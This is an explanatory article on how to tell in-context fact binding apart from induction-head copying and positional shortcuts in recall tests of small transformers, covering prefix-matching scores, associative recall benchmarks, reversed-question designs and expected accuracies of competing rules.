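# Telling factual recall apart from induction-head copying in tests of small transformers

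## Recall tests, induction heads and the problem of telling them apart

A recall test gives a language model some information and then checks whether the model can produce a particular piece of it. Researchers use these tests to study transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and to compare them with newer designs that need less memory. Answers are easy to mark right or wrong, but a right answer is harder to interpret because different processes can produce it. For example, a prompt might state that Orla was born in Ghent and later break off at "Orla was born in". A model could produce "Ghent" by linking a person, a relation and a place, or by finding an earlier copy of the last few words and repeating what came next.

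Much of the work on this problem uses very small transformers, often with two layers and an invented vocabulary. Researchers control all of the training data for such a model and can trace how it arrives at an answer.

### The induction circuit

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each position in the text it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes only the token at that position and where it stands. The network consists of layers, and each layer adds something to every vector. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. At position $p$, a head compares a query vector $q_p$ with a key vector $k_j$ from each position $j$ up to $p$, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1:

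$$a_{p,j} = \frac{\exp(q_p \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le p} \exp(q_p \cdot k_m)}$$

Each position $j$ also has a value vector, and the head adds the average of these vectors, weighted by $a_{p,j}$, to position $p$. When $a_{p,j}$ is large, the head "attends" from $p$ to $j$. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

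Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads that continues repeated patterns. Take a text in which token A came before token B, and in which A has just appeared again:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies over the identity of the token there. The vector at B now holds a record that A came immediately before, alongside B itself.
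2. In a later layer, the induction head acts at the second A. Its query encodes A, and its keys come from the records that the previous-token head wrote. The best match is the position of B.
3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the current position, in a form that raises B's logit.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Strict induction is the narrow rule "A B ... A, so B", in which the head matches one token and copies its immediate successor. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it isn't a memorised table of common word pairs.

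This takes two layers because the attention weight between two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions. In the first layer, the vector at B contains nothing about A, so a head at the second A can't pick B out until that information has been added. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, tested this on a recall task that two-layer transformers solve perfectly. A one-layer transformer reached 2% accuracy, and making it wider didn't help. The one-layer model reached 99% when they added a small convolution before the attention step, which mixes each token with its near neighbours and so gives the vector at B information about A.

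In a small enough model, the induction-head circuit is visible in the weights. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and found one dominant pattern in the weights for each step of the circuit: attending to the previous position, matching the current token against the retrieved one, and outputting the result. They then simplified the architecture and proved that training changes only 19 numbers if the weights start at zero and the data meet certain symmetry assumptions. Three of the 19 grew large, one for each step. A model that could learn only those three developed the circuit just as well, and slightly faster.

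Induction heads in ordinary trained models do more than strict induction, which matters for any test that tries to rule them out. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, whose replication appears alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, replaced the attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution this recovered. The ideal pattern recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, exact one-token matching (plus attention to the first token) recovered only about 65%, and adding matches on the last two tokens (two-token induction) recovered a further 10%.

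Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, by which they meant the general improvement in a model's predictions as a text gets longer. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect." It was causal for small attention-only models and mostly correlational for large ones. The proposal was influential, but later training experiments count against its strong form.

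### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads in a model, researchers feed it a sequence of random tokens $t_1, \dots, t_R$ followed by an exact repeat. Ordinary language statistics are no help with random tokens, so a model can predict the second half only by using the first. If $t_i$ stands at position $i$ and its repeat at position $R+i$, an ideal induction head attends from $R+i$ to $i+1$. The prefix-matching score of a head is its average attention along exactly those links:

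$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} a_{R+i,\;i+1}$$

A perfect induction head scores 1. Researchers average the score over several random sequences. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 30 sequences, with $R = 50$.

The formula uses only attention weights, so it measures where a head attends but not what the head then writes. A head could attend to the right token every time and use it for something other than predicting that token. Olsson and colleagues' definition therefore also requires copying, which means that the head's output must raise the logit of the attended token. Chen and colleagues measured copying separately. On the repeated sequences, they compared each head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token with its contribution to the logits of 512 random tokens absent from the sequence.

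Prefix-matching and copying scores agree less than one might expect. To find out whether the heads that carry a user's stated opinion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were merely induction heads, Chen and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads on both measures. Of the roughly 51 heads in the top 5% on each score, only seven were in the top 5% on both, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may come from the cut-off. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B reach a prefix-matching score of 0.3, so the top 5% probably includes heads with a fairly weak attention pattern. That study uses prefix matching alone, on the grounds that heads of little relevance often have high copying scores. This is a fair reason to start with the attention pattern, but it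 doesn't justify assuming that a head with the pattern also copies.

The number of induction heads in a model does not indicate how well it copies. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with 1.7 billion parameters and a dedicated copying component reproduced random sequences better than ordinary models did. On sequences of 128 tokens, the models with the copying component had 4 heads scoring above 0.3, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

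### Associative recall

The standard laboratory test of recall is even simpler than the Orla example. In associative recall, a prompt lists pairs of a key and a value and then gives one key again, and the model must produce its value. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, give this example:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, so 3

Strict induction solves the task. The previous-token head records at the 3 that the token before it was C, the induction head matches the final C to that record, and the model outputs 3. The model doesn't need to treat C as an entity or 3 as its property, and the task specifies no relation between them. Because the pairings are random and change from one prompt to the next, the model can't rely on memory of the training data and has to get the answer from the prompt.

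The classic version, which has one question per prompt and a vocabulary of about 50 tokens, turned out to be too easy. Models built from gated convolutions, an alternative to attention that uses less compute, solved it perfectly but still did worse than transformers on real text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) therefore introduced multi-query associative recall, which has a vocabulary of thousands of tokens and several questions in the same sequence. For "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" followed by the keys A, C, F, E and B, the correct outputs are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Formally, given tokens $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the correct output at position $i$ is $x_{j+1}$ if some earlier $x_j$ equals $x_i$.

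This task is strict induction by definition. The multi-query form tests how many pairs a model can hold and how reliably it finds the right one. It doesn't test whether the model can do anything other than match a token and copy the token that followed it.

The task is still in wide use in 2026, with small variations:

- Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, draw distinct keys at random, give each a random value and put all the pairs at the start. Filler tokens make up the rest of the sequence, with repeated keys scattered among them as questions. Of the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary, half are keys and half are values.
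- *Memory by Design* (2026) uses the original *Zoology* generator, also with 8,192 tokens, and models with two attention-like blocks.
- *MDN* (2026) places a separator between the pairs and the questions.
- *ZeroS* (2026) states the same rule as *Zoology*: the right output is the token after the earlier match.

With fixed pairs and clean data, the task no longer distinguishes between good architectures at moderate sizes. In *Voltic* (2026), seven models score above 99.8% in the standard condition.

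Even a copying test can have shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. *HLA* (2026) describes multi-query recall as the retrieval of "arbitrary facts", but reports that in early experiments, a straightforward way of building the data let models rely on unintended cues. The paper then samples its data from a larger pool to make this harder.

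### Three ways to be right

A correct answer on a recall test may reflect any of three abilities.

The model may be repeating a sequence from earlier in the prompt, continuing it as the text did before. Strict induction is enough for this, as is any rule that matches a longer stretch of tokens.

The model may have bound an in-context fact, which is a fact stated in the prompt. Test designers usually change these facts from one prompt to the next. Binding means linking an entity, a relation and a value so that the model can find the value from the other two, even when they appear in a new arrangement. A model that has bound Orla, birthplace and Ghent should answer "Ghent" when the question names the person and the relation in words and an order that the prompt never used.

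The model may instead have retrieved a fact that it learned in training and stored in its weights. In this case, the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model couldn't have copied it. Muşat and colleagues similarly distinguish between learning an association from context, which leaves the weights unchanged, and learning it through training, which stores it in the weights.

Binding can involve copying. A model that answers from the prompt probably uses match-and-copy, which covers any mechanism that finds a position by its content and takes a value from it. Strict induction matches one token and works only because the value is right next to it, while binding matches the entity and the relation together, wherever the value is.

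Some researchers would draw this line elsewhere. Arora, Rathi and colleagues describe the induction circuit as storing an association between key and value, and they note that cognitive scientists study association under the name of binding. The previous-token head does link "C" to the 3 when it writes "C" at the 3's position, but only because the tokens are neighbours. The link carries no information about how they are related. Whichever term one prefers, the two mechanisms should give different answers when the question doesn't repeat the original order, and a test can check for that difference.

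### Why the confusion matters

Researchers rely heavily on recall scores when they argue for one architecture over another. Transformers keep every earlier token available, which takes more memory and computation as the text gets longer, while recurrent designs compress the past into a state of fixed size and can lose some of it. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that recall accounted for 82% of the average gap between gated-convolution models and transformers on real text. Their automatic method counted a token as recall when it completed a pair of adjacent tokens that was rare in training and had appeared earlier in the same text. "Recall" in this result therefore means completing a repeated pair, and they say that language models often need looser matches than that. The MDN paper calls multi-query recall "highly predictive of language modeling performance". If so, part of the reason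 may be that the task and the measurement on real text both reward completing repeated pairs.

Lindqvist and Orvieto separated the cases by looking at rare words at their second mention in a text, at least 512 tokens after the first. When the same word preceded both mentions, four recurrent-style models (all variants of linear attention) had a loss 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than a transformer with standard softmax attention. When the preceding word was different, the gap shrank to between 0.02 and 0.20 nats. Most of the transformer's advantage on these words therefore depends on the preceding word being repeated.

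A similar pattern shows up when researchers improve an architecture. *DART* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a retrieval branch to Mamba-2, a recurrent model. The new design relies almost entirely on this branch for multi-query recall. In one setting, switching it off cut accuracy from 99.98% to 0.08%. In models with nearly 800 million parameters, the new design beat plain Mamba-2 by 16.6 and 11.7 points on two tests of extracting fields from documents, where the prompt tends to repeat the label printed next to the answer. On four question-answering tests, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 4.3. These results are roughly what one would expect if the branch mainly helps with matching and copying, although the comparison wasn't designed to show this.

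Low scores can also mislead, because they may reflect the training settings more than what the architecture can remember. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, fails multi-query recall at most learning rates and solves it within a narrow range that earlier comparisons could miss.

A model can also appear to take an answer from a document when it is recalling it from its weights, so claims about its knowledge can be wrong in this direction too. Lindqvist and Orvieto checked for this using questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, each with a supporting document. They tested two models of about 340 million parameters, one with softmax attention and one with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention. They prompted each model with either an incomplete statement, such as "The singer who played the Goblin King Jareth in the film 'Labyrinth' was", or the four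 words that precede the answer in the document, here "Goblin King (played by". Then they replaced every occurrence of the answer in the document with random words, so that David Bowie became "Syrup Check", and repeated the prompts.

| Model | Cue | Correct, document intact | Gives the substitute after the swap | Gives the original answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Statement | 44.0% | 16.4% | 13.4% |
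| Softmax attention | Four-word prefix | 83.6% | 73.8% | 3.8% |
| KDA | Statement | 42.7% | 14.4% | 14.6% |
| KDA | Four-word prefix | 69.8% | 60.3% | 4.8% |

After the swap, the original answer is nowhere in the prompt, so a model that still gives it must be using a stored fact. With the statement as cue, KDA did this 14.6% of the time, about as often as it answered correctly with no document (15.1%). Up to a third of its apparent reading comprehension on these questions could therefore come from stored knowledge. With the four-word prefix as cue, both models mostly gave the edited document's answer, as expected if they were copying.

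The gap between the two architectures also depends on the cue. With the document intact, softmax attention leads by 1.3 points when the cue is the statement and by 13.8 when it is the exact prefix. But the substitutes are implausible answers, so some of the drop after the swap, especially with the statement as cue, may occur because "Syrup Check" is an unlikely name for a singer rather than because the model failed to find it in the document.

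## What each way of asking a question can rule out

Take a prompt with four facts about two people:

> Ana city Oslo. Ana job nurse. Ben city Rome. Ben job cook.

Each word and each full stop is one token. A tester asking for Ana's city can end the prompt with "Ana city", which keeps the order of the fact, or with "city Ana", which reverses it. The right answer is Oslo both times, but a model can reach it by different rules.

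When the question is "Ana city", the last token, "city", has already appeared once before Oslo and once before Rome, so strict induction splits evenly between the two. Two-token induction matches the whole pair "Ana city", which appeared only once earlier, and copies Oslo. A perfect score on such questions rules out strict induction, but two-token induction could still fully explain the score. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) uses this design as a training task and calls it contextual disambiguation. The same token comes just before every candidate answer, so only the earlier context distinguishes them.

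When the question is "city Ana", the last token is "Ana", which is followed in the facts by "city" and "job". Strict induction therefore predicts a relation word, not a value. Two-token induction finds no match because "city Ana" never appears in the facts. A model that has bound Ana, city and Oslo still answers Oslo.

### Expected scores

The same reasoning works for larger prompts. Suppose a prompt contains $ER$ facts, one for each combination of $E$ entities and $R$ relations, and each fact has a different value. Each relation word then comes right before $E$ different values, while each entity name comes right before relation words only.

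A model can also get some answers right by guessing. It could use only the relation and pick one of that relation's $E$ values at random (any city), or use only the entity and pick one of that entity's $R$ values (anything about Ana).

The table gives the expected accuracy of each rule, calculated from the definitions rather than measured in experiments. Percentages are for the four-fact prompt, where $E = R = 2$.

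| Rule | Stated order ("Ana city") | Reversed order ("city Ana") |
|---|---|---|
| Strict induction | $1/E$ (50%) | 0 (predicts a relation word) |
| Two-token induction | 1 (100%) | 0 (no match) |
| Relation-only guessing | $1/E$ (50%) | $1/E$ (50%) |
| Entity-only guessing | $1/R$ (50%) | $1/R$ (50%) |
| Random choice of value | $1/(ER)$ (25%) | $1/(ER)$ (25%) |
| Binding | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |

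The four-fact prompt is too small for a real test because three different rules score 50% when the question keeps the stated order. With ten entities and five relations, guessing from the relation alone scores 10%, guessing from the entity alone scores 20%, and choosing at random scores 2%. Strict induction and relation-only guessing get the same score on the stated order at any size, and only the reversed question separates them.

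Models can also mix rules. If a model binds correctly on a share $p$ of the questions and guesses from the relation on the rest, its accuracy is $p + (1-p)/E$. With two entities ($E = 2$), a score of 75% would mean it bound correctly on only half the questions.

The zeros in the table assume that the model may output any token. Many tests compare only a few candidates, which raises the score of every rule that would otherwise have output something else. In some of its experiments, *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* counts an answer as correct if it scores higher than a distractor, so random guessing gets 50%. Scores on such tests depend heavily on the distractor. For the question "city Ana", a model that attends only to the relation is right half the time if the distractor is "Rome" and always right if it is "nurse".

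### Matching two or more tokens

Two-token induction belongs to a family of rules that match longer and longer stretches. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, in *Transformers on Markov data*, define an induction head of order $k$ as one whose attention from the final position $T$ to an earlier position $n$ is highest exactly when

$$x_{n-j} = x_{T-j+1} \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, k.$$

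In words, the $k$ tokens before position $n$ are the same as the last $k$ tokens of the prompt. Setting $k=1$ gives the matching step of strict induction, and $k=2$ gives that of two-token induction. The simplest way to build such a head takes two layers, with $k$ heads in the first. Head $j$ copies the token from $j$ places back into each position, so each position stores the $k$ tokens before it. The second layer then compares these stored tokens with the end of the prompt.

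Small models can do two-token induction, so a tester can't ignore it. Rajaraman and colleagues trained transformers on random sequences in which the next token depends on the previous $k$. A model with two layers and one head in each learned the task for $k$ as large as 4, and a three-layer model learned it for $k=8$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) later proved that two layers with one head each can represent the rule for any $k$, given the usual feedforward blocks and layer normalisation.

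Trained models also develop these heads without anyone building them in. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer on strings from randomly generated formal languages. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, and together they passed on the identity of the last two tokens. The head in layer 5 attended to the token that had followed an earlier copy of that pair. Some models match even longer stretches. *Repeat After Me* (2024) trained a transformer to copy random strings, then tested it on strings in which a run of $n$ tokens occurred twice. Accuracy held up for runs of up to four tokens and began to fall at five, roughly as expected if the model finds its place by matching about five tokens.

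Models tend to learn shorter matches before longer ones. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), a two-layer model had to use the last two tokens. Both first-layer heads initially attended to the previous token, and performance plateaued for a long time before one head switched to the token two places back. So a model that confuses Oslo with Rome halfway through training may later answer "Ana city" perfectly because it has learned a longer match, which need not involve binding.

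The "no match" entry in the table needs a caveat, because trained heads don't simply stop when an exact match is missing. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that two-layer models fall back on partial matches. In their account, each earlier position $s$ receives attention in proportion to

$$\exp\big(\beta_1\,[x_{s-1} = x_T] + \beta_2\,[x_{s-2} = x_{T-1}]\big),$$

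where each bracket is 1 if the two tokens agree and 0 otherwise. Very large $\beta$ values give the hard rule, while moderate ones spread attention over partial matches as well. Standard two-layer transformers that they trained on sequences of this kind showed the same pattern.

With $e^{\beta_1} = e^{\beta_2} = 10$, the question "Ana city" gives the values in the four facts weights of 100 for Oslo, 10 each for Rome and "nurse", and 1 for "cook", so Oslo still has by far the largest weight. The question "city Ana" gives a weight of 10 to the relation words that follow "Ana" and to the full stops two places after "city", but only 1 to each of the four values. Partial matching of this kind therefore doesn't help with the reversed question, even if the test compares only the values.

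One construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can* implements the same rule with a different circuit, which behaves differently. It stores the preceding tokens as a single weighted sum rather than separately. At each earlier position, the token two places back has three times the weight of the token one place back. At the end of the prompt, the second-to-last token has three times the weight of the last. The head then compares the sums by the angle between them. For "Ana city", the sum stored at Oslo equals the sum at the end of the prompt, so their similarity is 1.

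For "city Ana", the similarity is 0.9 at the full stops after Oslo and Rome, 0.6 at Oslo, 0.3 at Rome and "nurse", and 0 at "cook". A model with this circuit would output a full stop if its choice were unrestricted. If the test compared only Oslo, Rome, "nurse" and "cook", the model would pick Oslo and appear to have bound Ana to Oslo. These weights come from a proof that the circuit is possible, and a trained model might not use them. Still, a tester who asks reversed questions should check the model's unrestricted output.

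### Copying by position in a fixed layout

Even with unrestricted output, a right answer to "city Ana" leaves another explanation. In all four facts, the entity is two places before the value and the relation is one place before it. A model can exploit this with the same parts as two-token induction:

1. In the first layer, one head copies the token one place back and another head copies the token two places back, each into its own slot. The vector at Oslo now holds "city" in the one-back slot and "Ana" in the two-back slot.
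2. At the end of "city Ana", the same heads supply "city", and the current token is "Ana".
3. In the second layer, a head compares the current token with the two-back slots and the previous token with the one-back slots. Oslo matches on both, Rome and "nurse" match on one each, and "cook" on neither.
4. The head copies Oslo.

Ordinary two-token induction compares the current token with the one-back slot and the previous token with the two-back slot. The second layer only has to learn the opposite pairing to answer the reversed question. In the construction of D'Angelo and colleagues, this would mean moving two blocks of a single weight matrix.

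This circuit does more than strict induction because it uses the entity and the relation together, an ability that the joint recall task in the next section tests. But it finds the value by its position. If a fact reads "city Ana Oslo", or if a filler word separates "city" from "Oslo", the head compares the wrong tokens. So a model that can answer the reversed question may still fail when the facts are rearranged.

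### Shortcuts that need no matching

Position can be an even simpler guide to the answer. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a special trigger token appears twice and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. There are $\ell_1$ irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and $\ell_2$ between the token to be repeated and the second trigger. During training, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ were always equal. If both equal $\ell$, the second trigger is at position $T = 2\ell + 3$ and the answer is at $\ell + 2 = (T+1)/2$, the middle position. A model that always copies the middle token gets 100% in training without checking what the trigger is, but fails once $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ differ.

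They proved that the variety of lengths in training decides which solution wins. Each length teaches the model a separate link between two positions, so the positional signal spreads thinner as lengths are added, while the signal for matching the trigger is the same at every length and accumulates. If length $\ell$ has probability $q_\ell$, the balance depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

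The ratio equals 1 when all sequences have the same length and is about 0.27 when lengths from 3 to 8 are equally likely. The model learns to match when the ratio is below a threshold that shrinks in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens, so more triggers require more varied lengths. Longer sequences also help. If the shortest length is 1, the number of lengths required grows exponentially with the number of triggers, but if the shortest length is already about as large as the number of triggers, the number required grows only in proportion to the number of triggers.

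The proof covers a one-layer model that is given the identity of the previous token directly and takes one large training step on each weight matrix. Three-layer transformers with ordinary training showed the same trend, but with a more gradual transition. Kawata and colleagues also examined the models' wrong answers. Models that relied on the shortcut often output the token halfway through the sequence, so their errors were evidence of the rule they used.

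Periodic sequences, including the repeated random tokens used to compute the prefix-matching score, have a related problem. If a block of $P$ tokens repeats exactly, the token to copy is always $P-1$ places back, so a head that always attends $P-1$ places back gets a perfect score without comparing any tokens. This matters for a small transformer whose training data consisted of such repeats, especially if the block length never changed, but it is unlikely to matter for a large pretrained model tested with an arbitrary block length.

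Breaking the repeating cycle separates matching from counting. After "K M T Q K M T", both predict Q. After "K M T Q M", matching predicts T, because T followed M earlier, while counting four places back from the next position predicts M.

Repetition can also reveal that a model copies by matching earlier text rather than by tracking position. An induction head has trouble when the same short phrase occurs twice with different continuations, while a head that tracks position does not. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) used this difference to compare the two mechanisms in a chatbot task that involves copying part of the input. Models trained on data with very little repetition did well on similar data and much worse on repetitive data, which the paper takes as preliminary evidence of induction. Models trained on the most repetitive data did worse on data with little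 repetition, and training with a moderate amount of repetition gave the best results overall.

### Designing the shortcuts out

The most direct way to rule out copying by position is to vary the order of the words, and the distance between them, from one fact to the next. One fact might read "Ana city Oslo" and another "job Ben um cook", where "um" is a filler word before the value. Associative Treecall, a task covered in a later section, varies the distance between key and value through the structure of its sentences.

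The layout of the facts has to vary within each prompt as well as between prompts. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) generated sequences in which each token depended on the token a fixed number of places back. That number changed between sequences without being marked, and three-layer transformers inferred it from context. One layer computed how well each candidate distance explained each token, the next averaged this over the whole sequence, and the last copied from the distance that fitted best. The transition probabilities stayed the same throughout, which made the task easier than recalling new facts. Still, the result suggests that a model could infer the layout from the other facts in a prompt if they all shared it.

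When a fact puts the value before its entity and relation, as in "Oslo Ana city", the vector at Oslo can't contain "Ana" or "city", because a transformer of this kind only passes information forward. The model has to bring the three together at a later token, such as the full stop, and retrieve the value from there. Strict and two-token induction can't give the answer even if the question keeps the original word order, because the token after "Ana city" in the fact is a full stop.

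A model that answers correctly despite all of these changes may still be matching and copying. For example, it could collect all the words of a fact into an unordered set at the full stop, then look for the set that contains both "Ana" and "city". That counts as binding, but it wouldn't be enough for facts such as "Ana teaches Ben", where the model also has to represent who teaches whom.

Each question should appear only once in a prompt. If an earlier part of the prompt contains the answered question "city Ana Oslo", a second "city Ana" is a plain repeat, and two-token induction answers it. Asking every question once creates a smaller problem, which is that the model can eliminate answers already given. Suppose that the prompt asks for the city of each of the $E$ people in turn and shows the right answer after each question. A model that guesses among the unused cities has a chance of $1/E$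 on the first question, $1/(E-1)$ on the second and so on up to certainty on the last. Its average is

$$\frac{1}{E}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{E}\right),$$

which is 75% for two people and 29% for ten, compared with 50% and 10% without elimination. One question per prompt avoids this. So does leaving most of the facts unasked, or scoring only the first question.

Each value should also appear equally often with every entity that could have it and at every position in the prompt. If Ana lives in Oslo in most of the training prompts, the model can store that in its weights. If two people share a city, strict induction gets more answers right than predicted in the table.

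The position of the answer in the prompt is easy to overlook. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs with lines such as "k=2" and "j=k", ending in a request for the value of one variable. The model had to follow up to four assignments and ignore distractor chains. Their method of generating programs tended to put the starting number of a long chain near the top. For much of training, the model used this pattern, favouring numbers from the first two lines, and reached 56% accuracy. Its accuracy was over 90% when the answer was on the first line.

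Accuracy later rose above 99.9% at every answer position, but the early shortcut remained. Wu and colleagues replaced internal activations to trace where the answer came from, and found that for most programs with the answer on the first line, the model still sent the number straight to the end instead of following the chain. Breaking accuracy down by answer position takes little work and can reveal such shortcuts while they still cause errors, but a high score at every position doesn't prove that the model uses the same method everywhere.

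The pool of possible patterns should be large. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), a two-layer transformer was trained to copy repeated patterns drawn from a fixed pool. With fewer than 740 patterns in the pool, it failed to learn a general copying rule within 20,000 training steps, although it could memorise the patterns if the pool was small enough. The exact threshold is specific to that setup, but a model trained on a small set of names and cities could fail in the same way.

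Finally, the tester can change one binding and see whether the answer changes to match. Swapping Oslo and Rome works better than replacing Oslo with a new city, because the prompt keeps the same words. The answer for Ana's city should change to Rome and the answer for Ben's to Oslo, while the answers about jobs should stay the same. A model that had stored "Ana lives in Oslo" in its weights would fail this test.

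The swap cannot rule out two-token induction or copying by fixed distance, because both give the correct answer before and after it. If the tester asks only about Ana, the swap also cannot rule out the crude rule "name the first city in the prompt", because Ana's city comes first both times. Asking about Ben in the same prompt excludes that rule, because the rule gives the same answer for both people.

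### Reversed questions in training or only at test time

The same reversed question supports different conclusions depending on whether questions of that kind appeared in training. If the training prompts include questions like "city Ana", with right answers, and the facts always have the same layout, training rewards any circuit that answers them, including one that looks one and two places before each value. A high score then shows that the model has learned more than strict or ordinary two-token induction, which can't answer these questions, but it doesn't show which of the remaining solutions the model found. Similarly, in the trigger task of Kawata and colleagues, a model could score perfectly on the training distribution with a rule that ignored the trigger.

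Suppose instead that training includes only questions like "Ana city", and "city Ana" first appears at test time. Nothing in training has rewarded a circuit for the reversed order. If the model answers correctly anyway, the way it stored the facts must be flexible enough to serve a question it never practised, which is much stronger evidence of binding. (The circuit with the single weighted sum is a reason for some caution if the test compares only the candidate values.)

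Failure is harder to interpret in this second design. In training, the token after "Ana" was always a relation word, so a model that continues "city Ana" with "job" is following the pattern in its training data. It may have bound all four facts without treating the prompt as a question. A marker that appears only in questions would help, but the model would still need to learn that the two words after the marker can come in either order.

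A compromise is to train on both orders but leave out reversed questions about some entities and relations, then test on those questions. The reversed format would be familiar from training, so a failure would be more informative than if the format were new. Success would show that the rule extends to words that weren't used in reversed questions during training. To rule out copying by distance, the tester would also have to leave some layouts of the facts out of training, such as those with the value first or with a longer gap.

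### Tasks that make the induction circuit necessary

The remedies so far are meant to prevent models from passing a recall test by induction alone. Researchers who study induction itself have the opposite problem, because models can often solve their matching tasks without the induction circuit. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) designed the task in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* to prevent this, and their analysis of which design choices matter is useful for recall tests in general.

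The task replaces words with random vectors. The context consists of $T$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$, drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution. The generator picks a hidden position $t_0$ at random and makes a query $e$ that resembles only the vector at that position. The model has to output a version of the next vector:

$$e = C\,e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V\,e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon.$$

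Here $C$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices, $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise, and $v$ is the target. The matched vector and its successor are independent, so there are no pairs to memorise. The matched vector also looks like every other vector in the context, so the model can only find it by comparing it with the query.

Gonon and colleagues describe two flaws in other tasks that let a model succeed without learning a general induction circuit. If the tokens that can be matched come from a small set that stays the same across prompts, the model can memorise the set and develop an induction circuit that works only for those tokens. In the Ana and Ben example, such a circuit would work for the names in the training data and fail for a new one. If the matched token differs from the rest in some simple way, such as having a different average value, the model can find it without using the query. A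 recall test would have this second flaw if the fact in question always came last in the prompt, or was the only one containing a certain word.

They also list choices with less obvious effects, including whether matches are exact or approximate, whether the model copies the next token or a label, and whether there are distractors. These choices can determine whether induction heads appear reliably, only under some training settings, or only temporarily during training. In their comparison of benchmarks, they leave the induction-circuit entry for multi-query associative recall blank to show that *Zoology* didn't study these circuits.

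With the shortcuts removed, transformers that solved the task used the expected circuit of a previous-token head and an induction head. The two heads appeared in successive stages of the network just as the error dropped sharply, and their scores rose close to 1. This held for models with 2 to 32 layers, although some training settings didn't lead to a solution. The circuit was also reusable. The researchers froze everything except the input and output layers and retrained a model to classify handwritten characters from a few examples. It reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation a new model needed.

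Recurrent and convolutional models of similar size did clearly worse, even with 30 times as many training steps. Two of them, H3 and Hyena, came from research aimed at doing well on associative recall, so a good score on associative recall evidently doesn't guarantee the more general matching that this task requires.

In Gaussian Match-and-Copy, the position of the match varies, but the answer always comes immediately after it, as the subscript $t_0+1$ shows. The task is therefore a strict test of whether a model can match by content and copy the successor. This limits its use for questions about binding, because a model could solve it perfectly and still fail every version of "city Ana".

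## Recall tasks in which one matching token is not enough

### Questions with the relation first

At least one team has trained a small transformer on questions that put the relation before the entity, as in "city Ana". *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a member of that team, describes an attention-only model with two layers and two heads per layer. Each prompt contained five to eight facts, each written as an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. The prompt ended with a relation, an entity and a question mark, and the model had to output the second entity of the matching fact. After training on 16 million examples, the model scored 100% on 8,000 held-out prompts. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) is evidently the formal paper on the same experiment, since the figures match.

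The team put the relation first so that the model couldn't answer by continuing a repeated pattern. Strict induction fails because the last token, the question mark, appears nowhere else in the prompt. Matching on the entity wouldn't help either, because a relation word or a comma follows the entity in the facts.

Training used the same reversed order, though, and every fact had the same layout, so the perfect score doesn't reveal which of the remaining rules the model learned. The team traced how it found its answers:

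1. At each comma, one first-layer head collects the entity and the relation of the fact that has just ended. The team calls this pair the fact's address. The other first-layer head collects the answer.
2. At the question mark, the address head collects the entity and the relation in the question.
3. The second layer compares the question's address with the address at each comma and copies the answer from the best match.

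The evidence for the first step came from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information out of a model's vectors. At the commas, probes recovered the address from one head and the answer from the other, both with 100% accuracy. The address also had a simple form. For each of 1,000 entity–relation pairs, it was almost exactly a sum,

$$\text{address}(E, R) \approx \mu + u_E + v_R,$$

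where $\mu$ is the same for every pair, $u_E$ depends only on the entity and $v_R$ only on the relation. The sum accounted for 99.8% of the variation between pairs.

A sum is the same in either order, which would explain how a question with the relation first can match a fact with the entity first. The mechanism is match-and-copy but not next-token copying, because the token after each comma belongs to the next fact. It resembles a possibility raised in the previous section, that a model gathers the words of a fact into an unordered set at the full stop.

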